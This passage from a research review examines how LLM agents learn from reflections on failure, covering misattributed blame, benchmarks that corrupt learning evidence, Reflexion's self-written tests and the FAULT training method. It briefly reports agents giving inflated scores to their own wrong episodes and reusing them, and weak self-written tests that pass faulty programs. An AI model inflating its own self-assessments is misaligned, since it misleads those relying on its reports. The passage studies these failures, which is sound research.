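Huang and colleagues then asked whether agents avoid a mistake more often when the model has understood the earlier failure. They looked at single-step mistakes and sorted the tests by how far the model got through the sequence of noticing the failure, finding its step and explaining it:

| What the model got right | Tests | Avoidance when right | Avoidance otherwise |
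|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the failure | 3,302 | 0.385 | 0.250 |
| Noticed it and found the step | 745 | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| Noticed it, found the step and explained it | 363 | 0.485 | 0.373 |

As expected, agents avoided the mistake more often after a fully correct reflection. But finding the right step was associated with avoiding it less often.

The 745 tests where the model had the right step include the 363 where it also had the right explanation. Agents avoided the mistake in about 258 of the 745 (745 × 0.346) and about 176 of the 363 (363 × 0.485). They therefore avoided it in about 82 of the 382 tests where the model had the right step but the wrong explanation, a rate of about 0.21. This rate was calculated from the published averages, and Huang and colleagues don't report it.

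A model that identified the right step but explained the failure wrongly went on to avoid the mistake about half as often as one that identified the wrong step. Huang and colleagues warn that blaming a harmless step may actively mislead an agent, but their numbers don't show this, because the 0.396 for tests where the model missed the step or the failure is close to the overall average.

Identifying the right step but misexplaining the error may be worse than blaming a harmless step, because it changes what the agent does at the step that matters. A lesson about a harmless step may not affect what the agent does there. If the agent that took a cup instead of a mug writes "I took the cup too late", it will go straight for the cup next time.

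This is still a correlation, because Huang and colleagues didn't randomly assign correct reflections to agents. Some mistakes are probably easy both to explain and to avoid. The mix of environments could also produce the pattern. Without any lessons, agents avoided 15% of target mistakes in ALFWorld and 58% in the shopping task, so the rate of 0.21 might be low only because many of those 382 tests came from environments where agents rarely avoid the target mistake.

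The categories are rough as well. If identifying the step was scored as strictly as in the reflection test, some of the answers counted as wrong were nearly right. The judgments of correctness appear to come from BenchTrace's separate questions, so the agent may have stored a different lesson. Researchers could test whether the explanation matters by taking one past failure and randomly giving agents a true explanation, a false explanation of the same step, or no lesson.

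### Forgetting over ten episodes

Even a good lesson may not last. Huang and colleagues report that agents forget early lessons as other episodes pile up. Their evidence comes from Jericho with Qwen3-32B, in tests where the agent returned to the same episode it had learned from. The columns give the number of records it received, including the one with the relevant mistake:

| Agent design | 1 record | 5 records | 10 records |
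|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

EvoTest, which rewrites its own prompt as well as storing memories, fell from 48.1% to 16.7%. But the agent without lessons also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, and forgetting can't explain that drop because it had no lessons to forget. The tests at ten records must therefore have been harder, or too few to give stable results. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 11 or 12 tests per design, where one test moves the rate by eight or nine points.

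Agents are still likely to forget early reflections, at least if their memory is small. In the original Reflexion loop, an early reflection would usually have dropped out of memory long before the agent wrote its tenth. This forgetting limits the damage from false lessons as much as the benefit from true ones.

### Lessons from hard failures rarely help on new tasks

An agent that carries lessons between tasks needs them to work on tasks it hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues tested the lessons their agents wrote after repeated failures, both by letting the agent retry the failed tasks and by running it on held-out tasks with its memory fixed.

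The retries sometimes succeeded, but results on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or got worse. The paper singles out these examples:

| Held-out tasks | Model and lesson store | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Reddit | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 47.8% | 47.8% |
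| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 21.6% | 32.2% |

The WebShop figures are average scores, and the others are shares of tasks solved. The drop from 25.9% to 7.4% is based on only 27 Reddit tasks, with the agent going from solving seven to solving two. Zhao and colleagues also extended the learning period in ALFWorld to 800 tasks with three models, and still found no lasting improvement on held-out tasks.

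### Keeping only the correct lessons

Many of these lessons blamed the wrong thing, so Zhao and colleagues had people check the stored lessons and kept only those verified as correct. They then compared the full memory, the verified memory and no memory on the same tasks in five settings. They ran Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and customer service, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop.

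Removing the unverified lessons modestly improved retries of the failed tasks in all five settings. This is better evidence that wrong lessons do harm than the memory-wiping reruns provide, because the agents kept their correct lessons and faced the same tasks in each condition. It isn't conclusive, because the verified memory was also shorter, which might have helped by leaving less irrelevant text in the prompt. Deleting the same number of lessons at random would have controlled for that.

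On held-out tasks, agents with the verified lessons scored at or below the no-memory baseline in four of the five settings. The held-out sets contained 134 ALFWorld tasks, 100 customer-service tasks and 80 WebShop tasks, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. But a large benefit from correct lessons should have appeared in more than one setting. Zhao and colleagues found that the verified lessons were specific to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

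Better credit assignment would help only to a limited extent by itself, because an agent could name the decisive step correctly every time and still learn nothing it can use in a new environment. For example, "The lamp is on desk 1" is true and useful for a second attempt in the same room, but it doesn't help in a different room.

### What helps more than a better diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues next changed what the agents learned from, using Qwen3.5-27B throughout. In one condition, the agents saw the official verdict on each failure, which was far more detailed than pass or fail. In customer service, it could list the actions they should have taken, including the order number and the customer's new address. In WebShop, it gave separate scores for the product type, attributes, options and price.

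In another condition, the agent could test its ideas in the environment while it reflected. It had ten extra turns for this, then one turn to write a summary.

Both kinds of help led to limited gains on held-out tasks compared with failures alone, and raising the number of extra turns from 5 to 20 added little. These results count against the idea that a vague outcome signal is the main obstacle, at least for new tasks. An agent that knows which order it should have changed still has to work out a rule that applies to the next customer.

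On all four websites in the study, and on WebShop with SkillOpt, the agents that learned only from successful trajectories had the highest final results. Agents that learned from both successes and failures also improved, but usually by less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failure shows only that something went wrong.

However, the agents learned from different tasks in the two conditions. The successes came from tasks the model had solved all three times, and the failures from tasks it had failed all three times. The easier tasks may have been more like the held-out ones, which the researchers didn't select for difficulty. So some of the advantage could come from the tasks rather than from whether the agent succeeded. A cleaner test would compare lessons from successes and failures on the same tasks, using ones the model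 solves about half the time.

Lessons from failure can help on new tasks under better conditions. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on requests that required several tools, which the agent first had to find in a large collection. Each condition covered 720 requests:

| Lessons in memory | Correct final answers | Needed tools found | Turns per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.2% | 6.1 |
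| From failures | 71.0% | 81.0% | 6.3 |
| From successes | 72.2% | 78.7% | 5.4 |
| From both | 73.2% | 81.1% | 5.5 |

All three kinds of memory improved accuracy by more than chance would easily explain, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Lessons from failures mainly got the agent to search more thoroughly. On one request that needed ten pieces of evidence, the agent without lessons ran a single general search and selected tools for 20% of what the user wanted. With lessons from failures, it ran five separate searches and reached 80%. With lessons from successes, it also reached 80%, but in five turns instead of ten.

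The lessons also helped outside the area they came from. The researchers took the memory built up on one user's requests and gave it, unchanged, to an agent working for a user with very different interests. Averaged over transfers in both directions, accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. An agent that built its own memory reached 78%.

These results may look better than those of Zhao and colleagues because blame was easier to assign. A wrong tool call failed immediately, so the agent could see which step had gone wrong. There were other differences too. "Failure" here means any part of an episode that went badly, even if the episode ended well. The agent could already handle about two thirds of the requests. Its memory held at most ten lessons of each kind, and a model regularly merged or removed them. We can't tell which of these differences matters most, but the results show that lessons from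 failure can be useful.

### How a lesson can cause the next failure

Applying a lesson too widely is one of the better-supported ways for a lesson to do harm. Huang and colleagues tested it in Jericho by changing how similar the test was to the episode the agent had learned from. These are the average scores after one episode of learning with Qwen3-32B:

| Agent design | Same episode | Same subtask, different episode | Different subtask |
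|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 23.2% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| Reflexion | 26.5% | 21.6% | 20.1% |
| AutoSkill | 27.0% | 23.4% | 17.6% |

On a different subtask, which in Jericho seems to mean a different game, all six designs that learned from the episode scored below the agent with no lessons. AutoSkill, which stores reusable procedures, had the lowest score even though it apparently followed its lesson. It avoided the target mistake most often, in 46.2% of tests compared with 26.7% without lessons.

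One such lesson, from a reflection on the game *Detective*, is to go west from the outside area and stay out of the restaurant until the agent has checked the mayor's home. These instructions don't apply to a game without a restaurant or a mayor. A more general lesson from the same subtask is to examine any object that a character hands over.

The result needs to be replicated because all six comparisons use the same baseline, so an unusually good run by the agent without lessons would make every other design look harmful. The gap also mostly disappeared once the agents had learned from ten episodes.

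A lesson can also stop an agent from taking a good action. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) measured how strongly a lesson can affect an agent's choice of action in a saved situation from a household task. The model's most likely command was "open", with a probability of 0.935. Adding a lesson from an earlier failure lowered that probability to 0.005 and made "heat" the most likely command. The lesson passed the method's check, so the change was presumably an improvement, but a false lesson could suppress a necessary action just as completely. In the same experiment, the method rejected a navigation hint that cut the probability of "go to" from 0.835 to 0.148.

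These figures cover only the next command, not the whole episode. The closest thing to a full test is in *Is this machine playing?*, where the Eko agent built taller towers once its false belief about placing blocks was gone. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* argues more broadly that one wrong reflection could affect thousands of a long-running agent's decisions over several weeks, but it does not measure this.

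The evidence that lessons make agents repeat a failed plan is mixed. Huang and colleagues also counted how many times the agent made the target mistake in each test. In Jericho, Qwen3-32B made it an average of 3.31 times without lessons and 1.89 times with Reflexion, so reflections seem to have reduced repetition there. But the average rose to 4.41 and 4.72 with two designs that retrieve past episodes. Perhaps the model copied actions from the failed episodes in its prompt, as small models tend to do with failed calls. The same two designs didn't consistently increase repetition with GPT-4.1 or in ALFWorld.

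The claim that a wrong lesson makes an agent pursue the wrong task has the least support. The tomato and microwave examples may come from mismatched files, and the Pokémon agent's search for Tea is a single case that nobody reran without the false note. Researchers could easily test the claim directly by replacing "mug" with "tomato" in a stored reflection and counting how often the agent looks for a tomato while its instructions still ask for a mug.

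## What happens when the record or the outcome signal is faulty

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed an agent's lessons after it had written them. Researchers can also damage the evidence before the agent reflects on it, then see what it writes and how well its lessons work. Ordinary systems can damage the evidence by accident too, such as when a log loses text, a result arrives late and gets attached to the wrong run, or a test is wrong.

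### Four kinds of damage

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, introduced RSE-Bench, which damages one input to learning at a time and then tests the stored lessons on undamaged held-out tasks. The damage comes in four kinds:

- *Distracting instructions.* The request contains extra text, such as irrelevant background or a pointer to some other concern about the same material.
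- *Misleading evidence.* The agent comes across extra material while it works. If a question concerns 1 January 1982, for example, the page might also contain a clearly labelled record for 1 January 1981.
- *Missing fragments.* After the episode, the program deletes random blocks of 32 characters from the agent's text and the tools' replies, about a quarter of all the characters. It leaves no mark where they were.
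- *Mismatched outcomes.* The program attaches the result of one attempt to the record of another.

The tasks stay solvable and the scoring rules stay the same. With the first two kinds, the distraction is present while the agent acts, so it can change the agent's behaviour. The last two change only what the agent reads after the episode has finished.

Mismatched outcomes are the most relevant to credit assignment. Every record comes from a real episode and every result is genuine, but the agent has to explain a result that the steps in front of it didn't produce. To create the mismatches, the program gives each result a random delay and hands the results out in order of arrival, within groups of three. In this invented example, the second result arrives before the first:

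| Attempt | What the agent did | Real result | Result the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a cup in the coffee machine instead of a mug | Failure | Success |
| 2 | Examined a book under a lamp, as asked | Success | Failure |
| 3 | Heated an egg, as asked | Success | Success |

After attempt 2, the agent will be wrong whichever step it blames. After attempt 1, it may write in its lesson that taking the cup was right, the error Zhao and colleagues call false success.

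### How the experiment works

Yu and colleagues tested three ways of storing lessons. ACE reflects on each episode separately and adds to a list of rules. SkillOpt revises a document of instructions. RethinkSkill rewrites its whole document at once, based on the results of all the training tasks. Each method ran with GPT-5.2 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the same model both acted and wrote the lessons.

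Of the six benchmarks, one involves editing spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), two involve answering questions about scanned documents, and one is ALFWorld. The other two, SkillFlow and ContinualSkillBench, are sequences of tasks in which the agent can reuse what it learned on earlier tasks.

For each combination of method, model, benchmark and type of damage, the agent went through 50 training tasks three times. The program used another 30 tasks to choose which version of the lessons to keep, then tested that version on 80 new tasks, or 50 for SkillFlow. Fixed rules scored every answer, so the extra material could not affect a judge model's scoring. Yu and colleagues repeated the whole process three times and also ran it with undamaged evidence for comparison.

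### How much of the benefit survived

With undamaged evidence, learning raised the average score across the six benchmarks by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. With damaged evidence, the agents kept between 25.5% and 42.1% of that gain:

| Damage during learning | Average loss compared with undamaged learning | Share of the gain kept | Range across the six combinations of method and model |
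|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting instructions | 2.8 points | 42.1% | 27% to 69% |
| Misleading evidence | 3.6 points | 25.5% | −60% to 102% |
| Missing fragments | 3.1 points | 34.4% | −68% to 70% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 3.1 points | 35.5% | −2% to 77% |

Yu and colleagues report only the lowest and highest shares. The rest of the table is calculated from their published averages. A negative share means the agent performed worse than one with no lessons.

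Damaged evidence clearly hurt learning overall. Of the 24 average scores after learning from damaged evidence, 23 were lower than the corresponding score after learning from undamaged evidence. These comparisons aren't independent, because all four kinds of damage share one baseline for each combination of method and model, but chance would explain the pattern only if all six baselines happened to be high.

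The ranking of the four kinds is much less certain. Misleading evidence looks worst on average, but it did more harm than distracting instructions in three of the six combinations and less in the other three.

Some of the clearest losses occurred on ALFWorld. GPT-5.2 solved 84.2% of the test tasks without lessons and 96.3% with ACE's lessons from undamaged evidence. When the records had missing fragments, its score fell back to 84.2%. With RethinkSkill, mismatched outcomes lowered its score from 97.1% to 83.3%.

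Scores varied little between repeated runs, with standard deviations mostly below 3 points on each benchmark, but this may understate how much luck affects learning. On ContinualSkillBench, deleting a quarter of the record raised SkillOpt's score with DeepSeek from 52.1% to 64.2%, although the standard deviations there were below 1.5 points. It is hard to see why losing text would help so much. The result for RethinkSkill with missing fragments is also puzzling. The method works from a list of results and doesn't seem to read the records, yet the paper's diagnostics count all 150 of its inputs as damaged.

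Damage to the learning data lowered scores less with a stronger model. Yu and colleagues ran ACE on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.5, which scored 88.75% without lessons and 95% after learning from undamaged data. Missing fragments reduced the score to 90%, and mismatched outcomes reduced it to 91.25%. These drops amount to four and three tasks out of 80, too few to show whether GPT-5.5 was more robust to one kind of damage than another.

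### Inventing a failure

The random delays often left the results in their original order, so most outcomes still went to the right record. Yu and colleagues report mismatch rates for two methods on SpreadsheetBench with DeepSeek, 21% (32 of 150) for ACE and 15% (22 of 150) for RethinkSkill.

In 16 of ACE's 32 mismatches, the agent had succeeded but was shown a failure. The program only moves results around within a batch, so the total number of successes stays the same. In the other 16, the agent must have failed but been shown a success.

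In one of these cases, the agent edited a spreadsheet correctly but received another attempt's failing result. It wrote an explanation of how it had failed and used it to justify two additions to its rules. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent did the same in its reflections on the other successes that looked like failures. It had no way to report that a result might belong to another attempt.

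*Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a similar finding, in which models proposing changes to the software around an agent added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions presupposed failures. A reflection prompt such as "What went wrong?" also presupposes a failure.

ACE lost almost all its benefit on SpreadsheetBench when outcomes were mismatched. DeepSeek scored 79.6% without lessons, 90.0% after learning from undamaged data and 80.0% after learning from mismatched outcomes. RethinkSkill lost nothing, scoring 88.3% with undamaged data and 89.2% with mismatched outcomes. One guess is that a few false results matter less to a method that looks at all 50 results together than to one that explains each separately. However, RethinkSkill did lose 8 points on SkillFlow with the same model.

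A missing outcome may do less harm than a false one. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked through eight series of 20 physical tasks, such as fitting a peg in a hole, and wrote lessons with or without the official outcome. Over the last five episodes of each series, its average score was 98.0 with outcomes, 90.0 without them, and 71.2 with only its fixed notes on the task. The agent therefore learned a good deal from the record alone.

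The results for individual tasks varied widely. Seeing the outcomes raised the success rate from 25% to 65% for installing a gear, but lowered it from 60% to 30% for tightening a nut. Each of these rates comes from a single series of 20 episodes, so chance could explain much of the variation. A direct comparison would require giving the same agent correct, missing and mismatched outcomes on the same tasks.

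### Blaming the log

Yu and colleagues found that when fragments were missing from the record, the agent often focused on the record itself. In one failed spreadsheet task, ACE's reflection attributed the failure to garbled or truncated output, and the agent stored a rule about whether to trust what its tools return. But the program had deleted the text after the episode ended, so the gaps couldn't have caused the failure.

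To see how common this was, Yu and colleagues searched the reflections for mentions of garbled or truncated output. They also searched for claims that a step had been unnecessary, to check whether the gaps had led the agent to dismiss steps it could no longer follow:

| Reflections that mention | Records with missing fragments | Undamaged records |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or truncated output, SpreadsheetBench | 94 of 150 (63%) | 11 of 150 (7%) |
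| Garbled or truncated output, second set of tasks | 119 of 150 (79%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| An unnecessary step, SpreadsheetBench | 3 of 150 (2%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| An unnecessary step, second set of tasks | 34 of 150 (23%) | 28 of 150 (19%) |

Damaged records clearly changed what the agent wrote about. The increase in the first two rows is far too large to be chance, even though each set of 150 comes from one run that went through the same 50 tasks three times.

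It is less clear how often the agent blamed the damage for a failure. The detector seems to match keywords, so it finds mentions of bad output, not the cause the agent settled on. A reflection could mention the garbled text and still name the right step. With a quarter of the characters gone, "the output is garbled" accurately describes the record. The agent is mistaken if it concludes that the output was already garbled during the episode, or that this caused the failure. In the example from the second set of tasks, the agent had succeeded, so there was no failure to explain.

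Yu and colleagues treat the rate on undamaged records as the detector's false-positive rate, but some of those matches may be accurate. ACE reads only about the first 6,000 characters of each record, and the program also shortens long tool outputs during the episode. The paper doesn't report a comparison with human judgments. The difference between the two rates, 56 points on SpreadsheetBench and 66 on the other tasks, is a reasonable estimate of how many more reflections mention the damage and an upper estimate of how many more put the blame in the wrong place.

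Most of these remarks never became lessons. On SpreadsheetBench, ACE wrote 23 rules from the damaged records, and another keyword detector linked only four of them to the noise. Being unable to see useful text may have hurt the agent more than rules about distrusting logs did.

Yu and colleagues also left the gaps unmarked, which made the damage unusually hard to interpret. They did this because a marker would have shown the agent where to be careful. A real logging system could mark the gaps, and the agent might then stop blaming its tools for text lost in logging.

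Agents may also overlook a real fault in a tool when the fault leaves no visible trace, which is the opposite of the earlier mistake, where the agent with the damaged log blamed a tool that had worked. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), if a tool returns a wrong answer that looks normal, nothing contradicts the agent's plan, so its critique tends to repeat that plan.

### When the agent writes its own tests

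A specific outcome signal can also mislead an agent if it is wrong. Dixit and colleagues recommend explaining each "Nothing happens" reply in ALFWorld because they think more informative feedback would prevent false diagnoses. But the feedback would have to be correct, and the feedback in Reflexion's programming runs often wasn't.

The agent in those runs wrote up to six tests for each program. If the program passed them all, the agent submitted it. If it failed any, the agent reflected on the failure and revised the program. The tests could go wrong in two ways:

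- *A wrong test fails a correct program.* Suppose the task is to count the letters a, e, i, o and u in a word, but the agent's test expects "sky" to contain one. A correct program returns zero and fails. The agent then looks for a mistake in code that has none, and may break it.
- *A weak test passes a faulty program.* Suppose the program misses capital letters, but every test uses lower-case words. The program passes and the agent submits it. It writes no reflection, so it doesn't blame anything, and the mistake stays.

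Shinn and colleagues measured both in 2023. MBPP is the set of short programming problems on which Reflexion scored slightly below GPT-4 in Python:

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Faulty, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hard problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
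| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |

These rates describe the tests GPT-4 wrote more than three years ago, and current models probably write better ones.

Shinn and colleagues blame weak tests for Reflexion's poor result on MBPP in Python. They consider wrong tests less of a problem because the agent might notice the mistake and keep its program, whereas a weak test ends the loop by passing a faulty program. But the rate of faulty programs that passed was almost the same for MBPP in Python and Rust, and Reflexion improved on GPT-4 in Rust.

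Wrong tests may have mattered as well. Reflexion gained 8 to 11 points on the two HumanEval sets, where about 40% of the programs that failed the tests were correct. On MBPP, where more than half of them were correct, it gained 4.5 points in Rust and lost 3 in Python. The share for MBPP in Python was 59%, and if that also holds for the attempts that led to reflections, more than half of those reflections tried to explain the failure of a correct program. Four results are too few to separate the two explanations, and the problems also differ in difficulty.

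The paper doesn't state whether the rates cover every attempt or only the final programs. If they cover only the final programs, about 12 of the 23 wrong submissions per 100 MBPP Python problems passed weak tests, compared with about 1 of 9 per 100 on HumanEval. Weak tests would then explain much of the difference in wrong submissions between the two benchmarks.

Reflexion raised the HumanEval score by 11 points even though 40% of the programs that failed the tests were correct. An agent can still succeed after a wrong test rejects a correct program if it keeps the program or replaces it with another correct one. It can also read the test and work out the right answer, which is easier than noticing that a bare "failure" belongs to another attempt. But Shinn and colleagues don't report how often the agent recognised a wrong test, or what it blamed when it didn't.

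A weak test could do more lasting damage to an agent that learns from its successes. *Lessons from Luck* mentions work on memories in which agents scored their own episodes, gave inflated scores to episodes they had gotten wrong, and then reused those episodes.

### From a faulty outcome to a lower score

RSE-Bench gives better evidence about cause than run logs do, because the researchers rather than the agent chose the damage. When outcomes were mismatched, random delays determined which results moved, and all other learning conditions started out the same. The lower scores must therefore be due to either the mismatches or chance.

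The losses in RSE-Bench come from adding more errors to an already imperfect process, so they don't measure the full harm from bad credit assignment. The agents that learned from undamaged evidence gained 2.6 to 6.5 points, even though they presumably also blamed the wrong thing some of the time, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did in roughly a quarter to a half of their updates.

A score can also be lower because the agent lost useful lessons, rather than because it followed a false one. In the SpreadsheetBench run that Yu and colleagues examined closely, ACE wrote 28 rules from mismatched outcomes, and a keyword detector linked 12 of them to the noise. When the program compared the versions on the 30 selection tasks, the empty starting version did best, so the agent went into the final test with no lessons. Because of the mismatches, it had lost the useful rules along with the false ones.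 This fits its average score of 80.0%, almost the same as the 79.6% without learning. The paper's summary of the same condition lists a later version that contains rules, so the other runs may have ended differently.

In another case study, the agent saw false results for 6 of the 50 tasks in one round, and all 11 rules in its final memory came from that round. It cited one of them in all 50 test tasks. But the agent had justified its rules with a claim about nearly all the failures in the round, so Yu and colleagues couldn't trace any particular rule to a particular false result.

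A stable score can be just as misleading, because someone who sees only the scores might conclude that the method resisted the damage. On SkillFlow with GPT-5.2, ACE had no lessons at the end of learning in three of the four damaged conditions. Its scores in those conditions were about as good as after undamaged learning, mainly because undamaged learning hadn't helped either (31.3%, compared with 32.7% for an agent with no lessons).

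Some rules combine a useful part with a harmful one. After learning from misleading evidence on SpreadsheetBench, ACE had a rule that joined a sensible precaution to a warning about the distracting material. It cited this rule in 75 of the 80 test tasks and solved 56 of them. As with the mug reflection, deleting the whole rule would also remove the useful part, and one can't tell from an average score which part helped.

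Another of ACE's rules from the same condition was not to modify worksheets that the task didn't name. This made sense while the workbooks contained distracting sheets. On an undamaged task, however, the agent calculated the right value but left it in a spare column because it treated the correct location as off limits. With these lessons, the agent failed 11 tasks that it could solve both without lessons and with lessons from undamaged evidence. In seven of the 11, it had used a rule linked to the noise. Yu and colleagues point out that this is only an association, and that they would need to rerun the tasks with one rule removed at a time to show which rules caused the failures.

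## Methods that check or train the diagnosis

Agents often blame the wrong cause for a failure, so several research groups have built methods that test a diagnosis before an agent learns from it. The easiest test is to check whether the evidence the diagnosis cites exists. Researchers can also check whether independent judges agree, whether changing the suspect step changes the outcome, and whether the agent does better afterwards. These tests take more work, but most of them give better evidence about the cause.

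Many of these methods retrain the model instead of only giving it lessons to read. Their results therefore show whether better credit assignment helps an agent learn, but don't directly measure how it would affect an agent in the Reflexion loop.

### Checking that the evidence exists

*My FAULT*, published in October 2026, describes a training method called FAULT that turns an agent's own diagnoses into penalties for particular steps. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same score. It also learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so when they all end the same way, such as in failure, it has no difference to learn from. This happened in 59% to 64% of the groups of attempts in the paper's early ALFWorld runs.

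FAULT adds four steps to the training:

1. *Diagnose.* After an episode, the agent reads its own trajectory and the outcome, and lists up to five errors. For each error it gives a type from a fixed table, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. It does this three times per episode.
2. *Verify.* A program discards an error if its type isn't in the table, if the step never happened, or if the quotation doesn't match the text of that step character for character.
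3. *Price.* A regression estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure.
4. *Penalize.* The program calculates a total penalty for the episode and divides it among the cited steps. Training then makes the actions at those steps less likely.

The agents are small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, so they first have to learn to write such a diagnosis. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed 2,880 ALFWorld episodes and sorted the errors using the fixed table of 25 specific types in eight families. The Qwen3 model then trained on most of these diagnoses.

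The regression compares only attempts at the same task, because otherwise a hard task would make every error that occurs in it look expensive. Suppose the agent tries a task twice and succeeds once. If *x* is the number of errors of some type per step, the regression puts the probability that attempt A was the successful one at

exp(β*x*ᴬ) / [exp(β*x*ᴬ) + exp(β*x*ᴮ)].

With β = −5, an error rate of 0.05 in attempt A and 0.20 in attempt B, this comes to 0.68. The fitting procedure looks for the values of β, one per type of error, that make the observed successes most probable, with some correction for small samples. The type with the most negative β gets a price of 1, and the program scales the other negative ones in proportion. If two types had coefficients of −5 and −2, their prices would be 1 and 0.4. A type with a positive coefficient costs nothing. (The first set of prices also takes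 into account how much each error rate varies.)

The total penalty for an episode is then

penalty = λ × (sum of the prices of its verified errors) / (number of steps),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the number of steps keeps long episodes from looking worse only because they leave more room for errors. Take an invented episode of 20 steps with two errors priced at 1 and one priced at 0.4. Its score is 2.4 / 20, or 0.12, and with a strength of 0.5 the penalty is 0.06. The program divides this in proportion to the prices:

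| Error | Price | Penalty | Penalty with extra weight on the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Second | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.06 | 0.0725 |

The last column follows the rule in the ALFWorld runs, which gives the earliest error 50% more weight because later errors may follow from it. The penalties in those runs were also much larger. A success was worth 10 points and the strength peaked at 79.5, so at the peak the invented episode's penalty would reach the cap of 9 points. The cap stops the penalty from cancelling the whole difference between success and failure. After the peak, the strength fell to zero by the end of training.

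### What a genuine quotation leaves open

A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the quoted step caused the failure. In the episode with the mug and the desklamp, the agent could blame itself for taking the mug before looking for the lamp, and correctly quote the command "take mug 1 from desk 1". The diagnosis would pass if the table had a suitable type, even though the order was harmless. A diagnosis that reports a symptom could pass as easily.

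The quotation check also rejected only 4.6% of the 14,484 error reports from the strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It should be more useful with a weak model that invents events, but it can't catch cases where a model misinterprets an event that happened.

The fixed table limits FAULT to errors the agent made. This gives the agent less room to wrongly blame a broken lamp, but it may cause mistakes when the lamp really is broken, because the agent has no proper way to report that.

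*My FAULT* describes the prices as predictive associations, so they don't measure cause. Failed ALFWorld episodes always ran to the 30-step limit, while successful ones usually ended sooner, so an error that is common in long episodes can get a high or low price for reasons unrelated to its effect. The price for forgetting which places the agent had already searched started at zero and became the highest in the table after the first update during training. The price for misattributing the cause of a failure during the episode started at 0.48.

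### Results from FAULT

The fairest comparison uses three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model that had all learned to write diagnoses before reinforcement learning began. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares what different attempts did in similar situations:

| Training method | ALFWorld tasks solved | WebShop score | Search questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
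| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

On ALFWorld, FAULT solved 122 of 134 tasks and GiGPO solved 108. The choice of test tasks would not easily explain a gap that large, but each figure comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result. The WebShop comparison is weaker because FAULT's training gave partial credit for nearly correct purchases and the other methods' training didn't.

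FAULT did worse than both baselines on the search questions, which allow at most four steps. *My FAULT* suggests that in such short episodes the final result is already close to the mistake, so locating it helps less. The harm from wrong diagnoses would then outweigh the benefit of correct ones.

Learning to write diagnoses seems to have helped by itself. GRPO solved 49.3% of the ALFWorld tasks when it started from the original model, and the diagnosis training added 22 points before FAULT applied any penalty. The gain for GiGPO was 7 points. The training data also included a few examples of successful actions, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the diagnoses.

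To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the decisive step in failed training episodes without seeing the penalties. FAULT's most heavily penalized step was the one Qwen3.8-Max marked in 82 of 300 failures, compared with about 10 expected from picking one of the 30 steps at random. GiGPO's most heavily penalized step matched in 21 of 300 of its own failures, and typically came five steps after the marked one.

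FAULT locates errors much better than GiGPO does, but more than 70% of its largest penalties still missed the step the judge identified as the error. The judge can also be wrong. When it labeled 48 episodes a second time, its second answer was within one step of its first in only 75% of cases, and no one reran the episodes to check either answer.

The diagnoses were also imperfect before reinforcement learning began. On 200 episodes kept out of its training, the small model placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer 48% of the time, below the paper's target of 60%. It put 31% of the errors it diagnosed outside the fixed table, above the limit of 10%. That share had fallen to about 16% by the end of training.

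At the start of training, 91% of FAULT's penalty fell on invalid actions and on commands that returned "Nothing happens". Finding most of these steps didn't require a good diagnosis, since the program that listed failed actions for a Reflexion agent could have found them without any model. By the end of training, their share of the penalty was 18%, partly because the agent made fewer such mistakes.

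The paper's variants don't show which part of FAULT matters most. Keeping the original prices throughout gave 89.6%, only two tasks fewer than the full method, so updating them may add little. An earlier design that spread the penalty evenly over all the steps reached 77.6%, which suggests that it matters which steps are penalized, but that design also differed in several other ways. No variant removed the quotation check.

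### Asking a second judge

A model can quote the record accurately and still misread it, but a second model might misread it differently. *AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of agents that share a library of skills. When the team succeeds, every skill it used gets credit. When the team fails, two language-model judges read the record and try to name the skill responsible.

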